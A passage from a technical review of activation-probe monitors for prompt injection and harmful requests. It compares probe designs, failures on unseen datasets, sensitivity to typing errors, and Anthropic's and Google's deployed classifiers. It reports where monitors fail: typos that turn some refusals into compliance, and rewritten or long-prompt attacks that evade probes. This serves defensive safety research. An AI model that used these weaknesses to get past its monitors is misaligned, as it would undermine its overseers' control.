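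Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 50%. Of the top 50 features on Llama, 14 (28%) are shortcuts, and the share reaches 44% across the models tested. The share depends heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, it is 14% with a cutoff of 30% and 56% with a cutoff of 70%.

The metric would also label some legitimate features as shortcuts. If only one dataset contained instructions hidden in tool results, a feature that correctly detected such instructions would lose its weight when that dataset was left out. The metric can't distinguish this feature from one that detects the dataset's formatting. Dataset size also affects the results. Mosscap, which accounts for the most shortcuts, supplies about a fifth of all malicious prompts, so removing it would change many coefficients even if the probe used no formatting cues.

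Fomin uses retention to explain individual decisions, ranking features by z_j × w_j × r_j instead of z_j × w_j. A feature that contributes 15.9 but has a retention of 0.1 then counts as 1.59. This changed the top 20 features for 98% of 1,000 prompts. The features that moved up had much higher retention than those that moved down, but multiplying by retention guarantees something like that. Showing that the new explanations are more accurate would require an independent test, such as checking whether changing the highlighted part of a prompt changes the probe's score.

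### Removing the shortcuts

Fomin set all the shortcut features to zero, which might be expected to raise the LODO score if they caused the drop. The average AUC on the six mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866, though Deepset gained 2.8 points and Jayavibhav lost 2.4. Fomin infers that other features carry the same information, and so doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap between cross-validation and LODO.

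The effect should also be small because the feature with 3% retention had already lost 97% of its weight in the probe that Fomin tested on Jayavibhav, so setting it to zero could barely change that probe's scores. Shortcuts should matter most in cross-validation, where the probe can still use them. A better test would be to delete the features and check whether the cross-validation score falls, although with so many features, others might again take their place.

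Fomin also tried a broader removal, projecting out the directions that predict the dataset, just as other researchers remove the refusal direction. This lowered the probe's performance on unseen datasets by 1.75 points. Removing only shortcuts should have left performance unchanged or improved it, so the drop suggests that the directions also hold some information about attacks that does transfer.

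Because 11 of the 17 datasets have only one label, a projection can't cleanly separate a prompt's source from whether it is an attack. The average activation of all malicious prompts is a weighted average of the malicious averages from each dataset, and the same is true of benign prompts. If every dataset had only one label, removing all the differences between dataset averages would also remove the whole average difference between malicious and benign prompts.

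### Seven attempts to close the gap

The projection was one of seven fixes Fomin tried, most from research on classifiers that must work in unfamiliar settings. Their effects ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7, while the gap they were meant to close was at least eight points.

Adversarial training adds a second classifier that predicts which dataset a prompt came from, and trains the first stage of the detector to prevent it from succeeding. Reweighting gives more influence to the datasets or prompts on which the probe does worst. Class balancing evens out the malicious and benign examples. In earlier trials of adversarial training and of Group DRO, a method that concentrates on the worst-performing group, performance on BIPIA improved by as much as 13 points while performance on Mosscap fell by as much as 9, and the results changed with the random seed.

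Reweighting can help little here because the probe already separates its training datasets almost perfectly, leaving few mistakes for extra weight to correct. None of these methods adds examples of the missing attack or harmless prompts in its format. If the probe classifies the Enron emails as malicious because most of the other emails in training contain attacks, reweighting those emails is a poor substitute for adding harmless ones.

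LeVi (2026), in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, tried to select the best training datasets for prompt-injection probes by how similar their activations were. Ordinary similarity was almost unrelated to how well the resulting probes performed. A different similarity measure, which LeVi calls RFD-based, ranked the best choice first 94.7% of the time, so activations may help predict which data will transfer.

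## Changing the probe's design and the prompt it reads

Fomin's seven fixes changed how the probe was trained, but its input was still one activation from one token. Two later papers from the same company changed that input. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi compared probes that combine the activations of many tokens. In October 2026, David and Fomin added an instruction after the user's message and applied the probe at the end of that instruction. All the probes in both papers detect malicious prompts, and none predicts refusal or jailbreak success.

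The two papers are not independent replications of the earlier LODO study. Fomin is an author of all three. *Latent Undertow* uses 29 datasets, including all 18 from the LODO study, and David and Fomin used 13 of those 18. Any peculiarity of the shared datasets could therefore affect all three papers.

### Five ways to read a prompt

*Latent Undertow* uses the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B and 168,440 prompts, 32% of them malicious. Its probe designs follow a scheme for monitoring Google's models set out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

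The first design is the usual linear probe on the marker that closes the user's turn. The second averages the activations of the last 16 tokens and applies the same formula to the average. The other three use every token in the user's turn. They pass each activation x_j through a small neural network to get a new vector y_j, then combine these vectors in different ways. Leaving out the constant b, the scores are:

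MLP: (1/n) Σ_j v·y_j

attention: Σ_h Σ_j a_hj (v_h·y_j), where a_hj = exp(q_h·y_j) / Σ_k exp(q_h·y_k)

multi-max: Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

Here n is the number of tokens, and h runs over ten "heads", each with its own learned vectors. The MLP probe gives every token equal weight. An attention head takes a weighted average whose weights depend on the activations, and a multi-max head keeps only its highest-scoring token.

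If one token in a 100-token email scores 10 and the rest score zero, the plain average is 0.1 and the maximum is 10. An attention head that gives this token 150 times the weight of any other produces a score of about 6. Averaging can therefore hide a short malicious instruction in a long text, while taking the maximum lets one misleading token cause a false alarm.

The linear probe's AUC was 0.998 on familiar datasets. The table shows its results on datasets left out of training. Only seven of the 29 contain both malicious and benign prompts, so the two AUC columns cover just those seven. The ± figures are standard deviations across datasets.

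| Design | Mean AUC | Pooled AUC | Accuracy, all 29 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one token | 0.814 ± 0.164 | 0.796 | 77.5% |
| Linear, mean of last 16 tokens | 0.863 ± 0.127 | 0.845 | 80.0% |
| MLP | 0.844 ± 0.131 | 0.747 | 79.8% |
| Attention | 0.918 ± 0.057 | 0.810 | 81.0% |
| Multi-max | 0.879 ± 0.084 | 0.839 | 82.1% |

A different row is best in each column. Labelling every prompt benign would give 67.6% accuracy, so the accuracies are less impressive than they look.

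The attention probe has a clear lead in mean AUC and the smallest spread, so much of its gain probably came from datasets on which the linear probe did worst. We can't check this because the researchers don't report each design's AUC for each dataset. The designs also differ in how they were trained, as well as in how they combine tokens. The two linear probes were trained for up to 1,000 passes over standardised activations, and the other three for up to five over unstandardised ones. The researchers trained each design with a single random seed, and Kramár and colleagues found that results vary considerably between seeds, particularly for non-linear probes.

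### Mean and pooled AUC

Pooled AUC is reliable only if the probes from different folds score on the same scale. Suppose one probe gives its two attacks 0.9 and 0.8 and its two benign prompts 0.7 and 0.6. A second probe gives its attacks 0.4 and 0.3 and its benign prompts 0.2 and 0.1. Each probe has an AUC of 1, but if we pool the eight scores, the AUC falls to 0.75 because the second probe's attacks rank below the first probe's benign prompts.

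Pooling lowers AUC most for the non-linear designs. Pooled AUC is lower than mean AUC by 0.02 for each linear probe and 0.04 for multi-max, but by 0.10 for the MLP and 0.11 for attention. The researchers conclude that non-linear probes can rank prompts well within a dataset while producing scores that aren't comparable between folds. Fomin's earlier results show a similar pattern for a neural network that read one token. It was only 1.7 points less accurate than the linear probe, but its pooled AUC was 0.841, compared with 0.912 for the linear probe.

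Pooling also changes which prompts the AUC compares. Among the seven mixed datasets, BIPIA and AgentDojo (a set of attacks on tool-using agents) supply about two thirds of the malicious prompts but only about 5% of the benign ones. Based on the published counts, only about one in eight of the pooled malicious-benign pairs comes from a single dataset. The pooled AUC therefore mostly compares attacks scored by one probe with benign prompts scored by another.

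Mean AUC avoids that problem but gives every dataset equal weight, so Deepset, with 546 prompts, counts as much as BIPIA, with 15,000. About 99% of AgentDojo is malicious, so a seventh of the mean AUC depends on how its attacks rank against about 50 benign prompts.

### Which design wins on which dataset

The averages don't show the large reversals between datasets. This table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified correctly at a threshold of 0.5. The first four datasets are entirely or almost entirely malicious and the last three are benign.

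| Dataset left out | Linear | Mean of 16 | MLP | Attention | Multi-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (attacks on agents) | 21.7% | 53.2% | 84.0% | 77.5% | 28.4% |
| InjecAgent (injections in tool results) | 100.0% | 90.2% | 35.8% | 56.1% | 6.6% |
| LLMail (injections in emails) | 79.0% | 38.4% | 44.3% | 22.7% | 22.4% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 43.0% | 65.5% | 52.0% | 64.2% | 68.2% |
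| OpenOrca (ordinary instructions) | 60.9% | 85.2% | 86.3% | 96.2% | 87.7% |
| xLAM (tool use) | 7.3% | 22.2% | 0.2% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| APIGen-MT (multi-turn tool use) | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 2.9% |

AgentDojo and InjecAgent both contain attacks on agents that use tools, but the best probe design on either one is the worst or second-worst on the other. The single-token linear probe has the lowest mean AUC of the five designs, but it is the best on InjecAgent and LLMail.

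Results on harmless tool datasets, which the earlier LODO study lacked, help explain the linear probe's 100% recall on InjecAgent. Linear probes also flag 93% of xLAM and over 99% of APIGen-MT, both harmless, when those datasets are left out of training. These results come from different folds, so they don't give the false-positive rate of the probe tested on InjecAgent, but they make its perfect recall much weaker evidence that it detects injections. By contrast, multi-max flags almost none of xLAM but misses 93% of InjecAgent.

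All five designs flag at least 97% of APIGen-MT. As with the many Enron emails that the earlier probe flagged, this is probably because the remaining training data has attacks in a similar format but few harmless examples. A more complex probe can't make up for the shortage of harmless examples.

The xLAM dataset supplies 3% of the prompts but accounts for 2.7 of the 3.5 points by which attention beats the linear probe in overall accuracy.

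Adding benign datasets didn't reliably reduce false alarms either. When Fomin trained on the smaller collection, the linear probe flagged 2% of OpenOrca. With the larger collection, a linear probe on the same model, layer and token flagged 39%. The researchers don't explain the increase. They used a different training procedure, so the new data may not be the only cause.

### Typing errors

*Latent Undertow* also tests whether ordinary typing errors affect probes on familiar datasets. The researchers made up to five small edits to each test prompt. They put a typo in the last word and another a few words earlier, replaced a final question mark with a full stop, added or removed a final full stop, and capitalised a letter just before a punctuation mark.

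These edits reduced the linear probe's recall at a 1% false positive rate from 97.4% to 85.4%, but its AUC fell only from 0.9980 to 0.9925. AUC can change little when recall drops this much, because an attack that scores just below the threshold may still score higher than 99% of benign prompts. Missing another 12% of attacks can therefore lower AUC by as little as 0.12 × 0.01, or 0.0012.

The researchers had already reset the threshold for the edited prompts, so recalibration can't recover this loss. Most attacks' scores barely changed, but one in 20 fell by at least 0.49 on the scale from 0 to 1.

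Errors affect the linear probe most at the end of a message, because the probe reads the marker immediately after the user's last word. Across three models, a single typo rotated the activation at the mistyped token by 43° to 56° on average, but the effect was less than 15% as large about ten tokens later. Replacing a final question mark with a slash rotated the activation at the marker by 26°, compared with an average of 35° between two different prompts.

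An MLP, which is more flexible than a linear probe, did no better at the same token, losing 12.5 points of recall. Reading more tokens helped, as this table of recall losses at a 1% false positive rate shows.

| Design | Errors near the end | A typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one token | 12.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Linear, mean of last 16 tokens | 0.9 points | 4.5 points |
| MLP | 0.3 points | 16.8 points |
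| Attention | 0.5 points | 3.8 points |
| Multi-max | 0.5 points | 3.9 points |

The MLP probe, which averages over the whole message, has the smallest loss when only a few tokens contain errors, because averaging dilutes their effect. It has the largest loss when errors occur throughout, because a plain average includes the damaged tokens, whereas attention and multi-max can give them less influence.

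Typing errors can also change whether the language model refuses. The researchers compared replies to 294 pairs of original and edited malicious prompts, using both kinds of edit and three models. The edits changed whether the model refused in 27 pairs. In 15 of these, the model went from refusing to complying, mostly when every second word had a typo.

Unfamiliar data is a bigger problem than typing errors. On the seven mixed datasets under LODO, the linear probe's recall at 1% false positives averages 38.9% before edits and 35.4% after the edits near the end. The drop is small partly because recall on AgentDojo and BIPIA is below 3% even before the edits. On SafeGuard, where the probe works well, the same edits reduce recall from 93.5% to 85.4%.

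### Reading the probe after added text

The effect of a typo fades within a few tokens, so the researchers added about 30 tokens of fixed, neutral text after the user's message and trained a linear probe on the activation at the end of that text.

The added text doesn't have to affect the model's reply. A language model stores intermediate results for each token of a prompt in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The model processes the added text using the cached results for the user's message. Once the probe has read the final activation, the software deletes the cache entries for the added text, and the model replies to the original prompt.

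On familiar datasets, recall at 1% false positives rose to 99.3% on clean prompts and was 98.7% on prompts with the errors near the end. Training the ordinary linear probe on prompts with random typing errors was less effective, with recall of 93.8% on the edited prompts.

The method also helped on unseen datasets, raising overall accuracy from 77.5% to 81.5% and recall at 1% false positives on the mixed datasets from 38.9% to 47.2%. A linear probe that reads one well-chosen token therefore did about as well as attention and multi-max. But its resistance to typing errors didn't extend to unseen datasets. There, the edits near the end lowered its recall by 4.5 points, compared with 3.5 for the ordinary probe, though its recall was also higher before the edits.

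How much the added text slows processing depends on the number of prompts in the batch and their length. For a single prompt, it added less than 4 milliseconds. For a batch of eight short prompts, it increased processing time by 40%, from 59 to 83 milliseconds. For eight prompts of about 1,500 tokens, the increase was 2.5%.

### What the added text should say

David and Fomin used the same cached method to compare different wordings. They trained logistic regressions under LODO on up to 2,000 prompts from each of 13 datasets, nine of which contain malicious prompts. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B.

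Their "suffix ladder" is a series of added texts of similar length, each with one more ingredient than the last. The lowest rung is an unrelated fact. Higher rungs are instructions to read carefully, to make a decision, or to sort the message into one of two classes. One classification text calls the classes "A" and "B" without defining them. The table shows the change in AUC, in points, compared with no added text.

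| Added text | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Make a two-way decision | +2.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Classify by grammar | +2.0 | +0.9 | +2.3 |
| Classify by length | −1.6 | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The meaningless labels worked about as well as naming the harm. On Llama and Gemma, scores with the two texts differed by less than one point, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of two points or more. David and Fomin conclude that asking for a classification improves the ranking, whatever the classes are. They don't know why. The request may make many properties of the message easier to read, or it may trigger the model's existing tendency to judge whether a message is safe.

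The claim needs qualifying because classifying by grammar helped on Llama, while classifying by length made the ranking worse. Neither criterion relates to harm, but their results differ by 3.6 points, nearly as much as the gain from naming the harm.

At a strict threshold, the wording mattered much more. The next table gives average recall at 1% false positives over the nine datasets.

| Added text | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
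|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 30% | 18% |
| Classify as A or B | 22% | 34% | 35% |
| Classify as malicious or benign | 51% | 35% | 42% |

On HarmBench with Llama, the A/B text raised AUC from 0.81 to 0.90 but reduced recall at 1% false positives from 24% to 5%. A text that named the harm instead raised AUC to 0.91 and recall to 45%. A developer who compared only AUCs would miss the 40-point difference in recall between the two texts.

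Naming the harm improved AUC in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. All three models use the same nine datasets, so the 27 results aren't independent. The gains were largest where the original probe was weakest, partly because an AUC already near 1 can't rise much.

Averages can also hide a large drop on one dataset. On Llama, asking the model to read carefully lowered mean AUC by only 0.4 points. But AUC on Mosscap, the password-extraction dataset, fell from 83 to 63 points, and gains of 7 to 9 points on HarmBench and Deepset nearly cancelled that loss in the average. The Mosscap drop can also make a classification text look better than it is. Naming the harm beat the "read carefully" text by an average of 4.3 points on Llama, but more than half of that came from Mosscap, and the median advantage was 1.8 points.

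### Better ranking or more comparable scores

David and Fomin's AUC has the same weakness as pooled AUC. It ranks attacks against a shared pool of benign prompts, which often means comparing scores from different probes. An added text could therefore raise AUC by making those scores more comparable, even if no probe ranks prompts better. David and Fomin acknowledge that scores can be offset between folds and advise readers to rely on changes in AUC instead of its absolute value, but an added text may change the offsets too.

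Another of their experiments avoids this problem by scoring both the attacks and the benign pool with the same direction. They computed this direction as the difference between the average malicious and average benign activations, leaving out one source of attacks, and tested it on that source. On Gemma, the AUC rose from 0.74 to about 0.93 when they added any of the texts, even the unrelated fact. Llama started at 0.93 and barely changed. This is good evidence that added text can improve ranking on Gemma, even if the text doesn't ask for a classification. On Llama, the 3.8-point gain could partly come from more comparable scores.

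Results for probes that combine many tokens also suggest that the classification request matters less than it first seems. The table gives mean AUC with and without the text that names the harm.

| Model | One token, no text | One token, harm named | Attention, no text | Attention, harm named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.897 | 0.936 | 0.928 | 0.953 |
| Qwen | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
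| Gemma | 0.917 | 0.949 | 0.936 | 0.956 |

The gains from the two changes partly overlap. On Llama, each change raises AUC by 3 to 4 points on its own, but together they raise it by 5.6. David and Fomin tested four ways of combining tokens on each model. At each model's main layer, adding the unrelated fact raised AUC by about 1.5 points on average, and naming the harm raised it by 1.7. For these probes, most of the AUC gain seems to come from adding any text, whatever it says.

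### Reading every layer

A probe can also combine layers instead of tokens. In a September 2026 preprint, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, describe HERALD, a classifier for harmful prompts that follows the last token's activation through the whole model. At each layer l, they find the direction v_l that best separates harmful from safe training prompts relative to the variation within each group. They then compute

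p_l = cosine similarity between the activation at layer l and v_l

For harmful prompts, p_l tends to rise from layer to layer, while for benign prompts it stays flat or fluctuates. HERALD summarises the sequence of p_l values with seven numbers, including its final value, its total rise and the first layer at which it exceeds a cutoff. A small neural network classifies the prompt from those numbers.

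Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD, which reads every layer of the model, on WildGuardMix and tested it on eight benchmarks, including a separate part of WildGuardMix. Average F1 was 86.3 on Llama-3.1-8B and 89.3 on OLMo2-7B. Using only the best single layer gave 85.5 and 88.5, so reading every layer added only 0.8 points on each model. Another comparison in the preprint gives a gain of 1.8 points on OLMo2, but it compares an average over eight benchmarks with an average over seven. The gain is 1.0 point when both averages use the same seven benchmarks.

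The preprint also claims that HERALD beats four separate safety classifiers on WildJailbreak with every language model tested. Its results support this only for OLMo2, where HERALD scores 98.4 and the best of the four scores 96.9. With the other three models, HERALD scores between 92.1 and 95.8.

The choice of training data made a much larger difference than the extra layers. When Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD on the Aegis dataset instead of WildGuardMix, its F1 on HarmBench with Llama fell from 97.6 to 84.9. The F1 of a simpler classifier that reads only the model's embedding layer fell from 93.1 to 79.1. HERALD still scored higher, but it lost 12.7 points, almost as much as the 14.0 lost by the simpler classifier.

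## Probes trained for use in deployed safeguards

Most of the malicious-prompt probes trained on public datasets had to recognise many kinds of attack at once. Anthropic and Google have instead trained probes to detect a single kind of harm, for use in the safeguards on their deployed models. Their results are the strongest evidence that a probe can remain useful on unfamiliar data. But each company tested its own system, mostly on private data, so outsiders can't repeat the main experiments.

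### Reading the reply as well as the prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's probe for detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe scores every token of the prompt and the reply, so the safeguard can stop a reply partway through. The training label indicates whether the whole exchange contains content that the model should refuse to give. Because the label depends on the reply, it is closer to a jailbreak-success label than to a malicious-prompt label.

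At each token t, the researchers join the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector ψ_t. The score is that of an ordinary linear probe with more inputs, which they then average over the last M tokens:

z_t = W·ψ_t + b

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

They set M to 16. If one token scores 10 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is −1.25, which is below a threshold of zero, so the one misleading token doesn't cause a false alarm.

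Training has a further difficulty, because each label covers a whole exchange while the probe makes a prediction at every token. A harmful exchange may open with harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push up the scores of those sentences too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give more weight to the positions with the highest scores:

a_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

loss = Σ_t a_t × BCE(y, sigmoid(z̄_t))

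The binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −log p for a harmful exchange (y = 1) and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one (y = 0), where p is the predicted probability of harm. A small τ concentrates the weight on the highest scores, and a large τ spreads it evenly. They use τ = 1.

Suppose an exchange has smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 4 at three positions. The last position gets 99.9% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is about 0.02, compared with 2.7 for a plain average, so scoring the opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is 4.0 instead of 1.4. This heavy penalty for one confident false alarm suits a monitor that blocks the rest of a reply after a single flag.

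A later paper, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), keeps the smoothing but replaces this weighting with a rule that several windows of text must support a prediction.

### Results on stored attacks

Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on about a quarter of a private dataset of synthetic exchanges. Using more of the dataset didn't improve the probe. The labels came from a classifier that Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4.

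The test set has about 7,000 exchanges written by red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The researchers excluded any red-teamer whose exchanges Anthropic had used to train classifiers. They set the threshold so that the probe would block 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. In this paper, a "refusal" means that the safeguard blocks an exchange, not that the model declines. An attack succeeds only if a language model with a scoring guide judges the reply harmful and the probe never flags it.

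About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. It did better than the smaller of two fine-tuned language-model classifiers and almost as well as the larger, which Anthropic built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's earlier linear probes had only matched a classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, 2025).

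The 1.4% is not simply the share of harmful replies that the probe missed. Cunningham and colleagues don't state how many of the 7,000 exchanges contained a harmful reply. If 1.4% is a share of all exchanges and half of the replies were harmful, the probe caught 97% of the harmful ones. If a tenth were harmful, it caught 86%.

The text gives no seeds or confidence intervals for this result. With 7,000 independent exchanges, a 95% interval would run from about 1.1% to 1.7%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because one person may submit many variations of the same attack.

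The test also holds out red-teamers rather than attack types. The new red-teamers may well use methods that the synthetic training data already covers, and the training and test data share a harm domain. This separates training from test data less strictly than leave-one-attack-out, but more strictly than a random split.

The researchers also tested other probe designs on the same 7,000 exchanges. Smoothing and the weighted loss each lowered attack success on their own, and using both lowered it most. The probe did worse with fewer layers and with windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens. Because the researchers compared these settings on the test set, the 1.4% may be slightly optimistic.

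A false-positive rate of 0.1% is ten times stricter than the 1% used in most academic tests, but it is easier to meet on ordinary conversations because few of them are related to these weapons. The probe raised more false alarms than the fine-tuned classifiers on harmless scientific requests, which are closer to the subject.

### The probe as a first stage

In Anthropic's full system, the probe selects which exchanges a second classifier examines. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. During a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system requires about 1% extra computation.

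The second classifier receives only the attacks that the probe passes on, so the system can't catch more attacks than the probe does at this looser threshold. The live tests of the system are therefore also indirect evidence about the probe. Red-teamers, who could adapt to the safeguard as they worked, made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions, and none that did so for all eight.

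One success in 198,000 attempts is a rate of 0.005 per thousand, compared with 0.009 to 0.019 for three earlier versions of the safeguard. But the true rate could be as high as about 0.03 per thousand, so this result can't establish that the new system is more robust than the old ones. Anthropic also changed the rewards and four of the questions between campaigns.

### Detecting cyberattack requests on Gemini

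Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose this domain partly because many harmful requests resemble legitimate security work, which makes them hard to detect. The training set had only 3,175 examples, nearly all short.

Four test sets had no counterpart in the main training data: ordinary coding requests in very long prompts (over 900,000 tokens on average), attacks in long prompts, harmful requests in known jailbreak wrappers, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten. The researchers discarded 1,711 of the 2,147 long-prompt attacks because the same requests appeared in the short-prompt training data. They set each threshold using validation data from different sources than the test data.

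The linear probes combine token scores by taking either their mean or the highest value of their moving average. The attention probe takes a weighted average over the whole prompt, while the "rolling attention" probe computes a weighted average within every ten-token window and keeps the highest. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best versions, designed another probe. The table also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, instructed to classify the prompt.

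| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, moving average | 11.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
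| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 9.7% | 11.3% | 27.6% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The attention rows show that either new data or a new design can fix the failure on long attacks. Adding long prompts to the training data cut the share of attacks missed from 88% to 1%, but training took 22 times the resources. Computing attention in short windows cut the share to 3% without any long training prompts. The AlphaEvolve design did nearly as well, but it was selected partly for its performance on long prompts, so the long attacks were not a fully unseen test.

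In a 900,000-token prompt, a 50-token request has a weight of only 1 in 18,000 in the mean, so it barely affects the result. The moving-average probe avoids this by taking a maximum, but it flagged 14% of long ordinary prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

Most of the probes missed a smaller share of known jailbreaks than of plain short attacks. The jailbreak wrappers may raise the score, but the test can't show whether they do because it contains no harmless requests in the same wrappers. Mishra and colleagues found that probes on open models flagged many harmless requests wrapped this way. Neither remedy for long prompts improved detection of rewritten attacks much, and the researchers say their techniques do not substantially reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

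The comparison probably overstates how weak linear probes are. On public classification datasets with no distribution shift, the same training procedure gave a linear probe a median AUC of 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression reached at least 0.94. Kramár and colleagues suspect that they tuned the procedure for larger probes.

They rank the designs by a weighted error that gives the most weight, 50, to false alarms on ordinary traffic. The stated weights for missed attacks and for false alarms on harmless security requests are 5 and 2, but the published totals fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks. With the stated weights, a monitor that never flagged anything would have an error of 8.8%, not far above the mean linear probe's 6.2%. A low weighted error is therefore weak evidence that a probe catches most attacks.

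The researchers trained each design with 100 random seeds and kept the seed that did best on validation data. For the attention probe, the weighted test error was 3.8% for the median seed, 3.5% for the chosen seed and 1.8% for the seed that did best on the test data. For the mean linear probe, all three figures were between 6% and 6.5%. The rolling attention probe beat the AlphaEvolve design in 51% of simulated repetitions of this selection, so the results don't show which is better. The intervals for probes reflect the choice of seed but not the size of the test sets, and the published percentages for harmless multi-turn conversations are consistent with a test set of only 61 conversations.

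### Synthetic training data for a broader target

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect interactions that could lead to significant harm, including medical and financial advice as well as misuse. Their label differs from refusal, jailbreak success and malicious intent, but the experiment tests a similar kind of transfer. The data and code are public.

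GPT-4o generated about 8,000 training examples in four languages. Each pair had one high-stakes and one low-stakes example, which GPT-4o was instructed to make as similar as possible. Tone, length and format varied across pairs. This makes simple shortcuts less useful, although a classifier using only word counts was 89% accurate on the training data.

On six external datasets, including medical records, social media posts and conversations with tools, the attention probe had a mean AUC of 0.916. It caught 43% of high-stakes cases at 1% false positives, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier. The results come from three seeds. The mean probe also did well, but a probe on the last token alone was consistently poor. A TF-IDF text classifier did much worse than the attention probe.

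The researchers had used separate development samples from four of the six datasets to choose the design. The other two datasets were completely new. The attention probe beat every language-model classifier except the largest on Aya Redteaming, a set of prompts written to elicit harmful replies. It did worse than all of those classifiers on Mental Health, a set of social media posts, and the researchers don't know why. Adding 32 labelled examples from a dataset's development samples improved the average AUC on the four datasets that had them.

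Some features of the test made it easier. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probe may partly have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes. The test also excluded examples that GPT-4o rated as intermediate, which a deployed monitor would still have to classify.

In a student project, Wiryadi (2026) translated the test datasets into Indonesian, which was absent from the training data. Mean AUC over ten seeds fell only from 0.905 to 0.896 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 on Gemma 3 12B. The drop from synthetic to natural data was much larger, at 6% to 13%.

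### Possible reasons for the better results

These probes differ in several ways from the ones that failed. The experiments isolate the effects of only two of these differences, the readout and the training data, and only for particular shifts.

Cunningham and colleagues varied the layers, smoothing and loss on the same test set, and Kramár and colleagues compared many ways of combining tokens. Both found large differences between readouts, but a richer readout is not enough by itself. On Gemini, rolling attention caught nearly all the long attacks but missed 42.5% of the rewritten ones, not much less than the 47.6% that the mean linear probe missed.

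The relevance of training examples seems to matter more than their number. The clearest evidence is the attention probe that Kramár and colleagues trained with and without long prompts. The high-stakes experiment, which added 32 examples, also supports this. In both cases the researchers added data from the setting where the probe had done badly, whereas Anthropic gained nothing from more data of the kind it already had. Anthropic's large synthetic dataset may be a major reason for its low attack success rate, but nobody has trained the same probe on a public dataset to test this.

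No experiment has tested the effect of a narrow target by training the same probe on one harm domain and then on several. A narrow target plausibly helps, because a probe for weapons-related content can rely on the subject matter, which stays the same when an attacker changes the wording. It doesn't guarantee success, since the Gemini probes make errors on rewritten attacks. It also seems unnecessary for good ranking, since the high-stakes probe covers many subjects and has a mean AUC above 0.9.

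The tests may also have been easier, which is hard to rule out for Anthropic's probe. A jailbreak can disguise a prompt, but a useful reply usually has to contain the harmful information, and the probe can flag it at any token. Probes that read only the prompt lack this advantage. Anthropic could measure the advantage by stopping the probe at the end of each prompt. It could also group the 7,000 exchanges by attack method, remove each method in turn from the synthetic training data, and report recall on the harmful replies that method produced.

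## How much each source contributes to the variation

Most experiments average their scores over held-out datasets, language models or classifiers, so it is hard to tell which of the three contributes most to the variation. When a paper gives a score for every combination, simple arithmetic can divide the variation among the three.

### A model of one score

We can write the score for one combination as a sum:

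score = overall mean + dataset effect + model effect + classifier effect + interactions + noise

The effect of a dataset (or attack) is the difference between the average score on it and the overall mean. Classifier and model effects are defined the same way. An interaction is the amount by which a particular combination of these factors scores above or below what their separate effects predict. Without interactions, the best classifier on one dataset would be the best on every dataset.

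| Term | What contributes to it |
|---|---|
| Dataset or attack | wording and format; share of positive labels; grader errors; what the remaining training data cover |
| Language model | layer and token position; for refusal and success labels, also the model's own replies |
| Classifier | how it combines tokens; its penalty on large weights; its threshold |
| Interactions | a success rate specific to one attack on one model; a threshold that suits one dataset but not another |
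| Noise | random seed; choice of training sample; size of the test set; rounding in the model's arithmetic |

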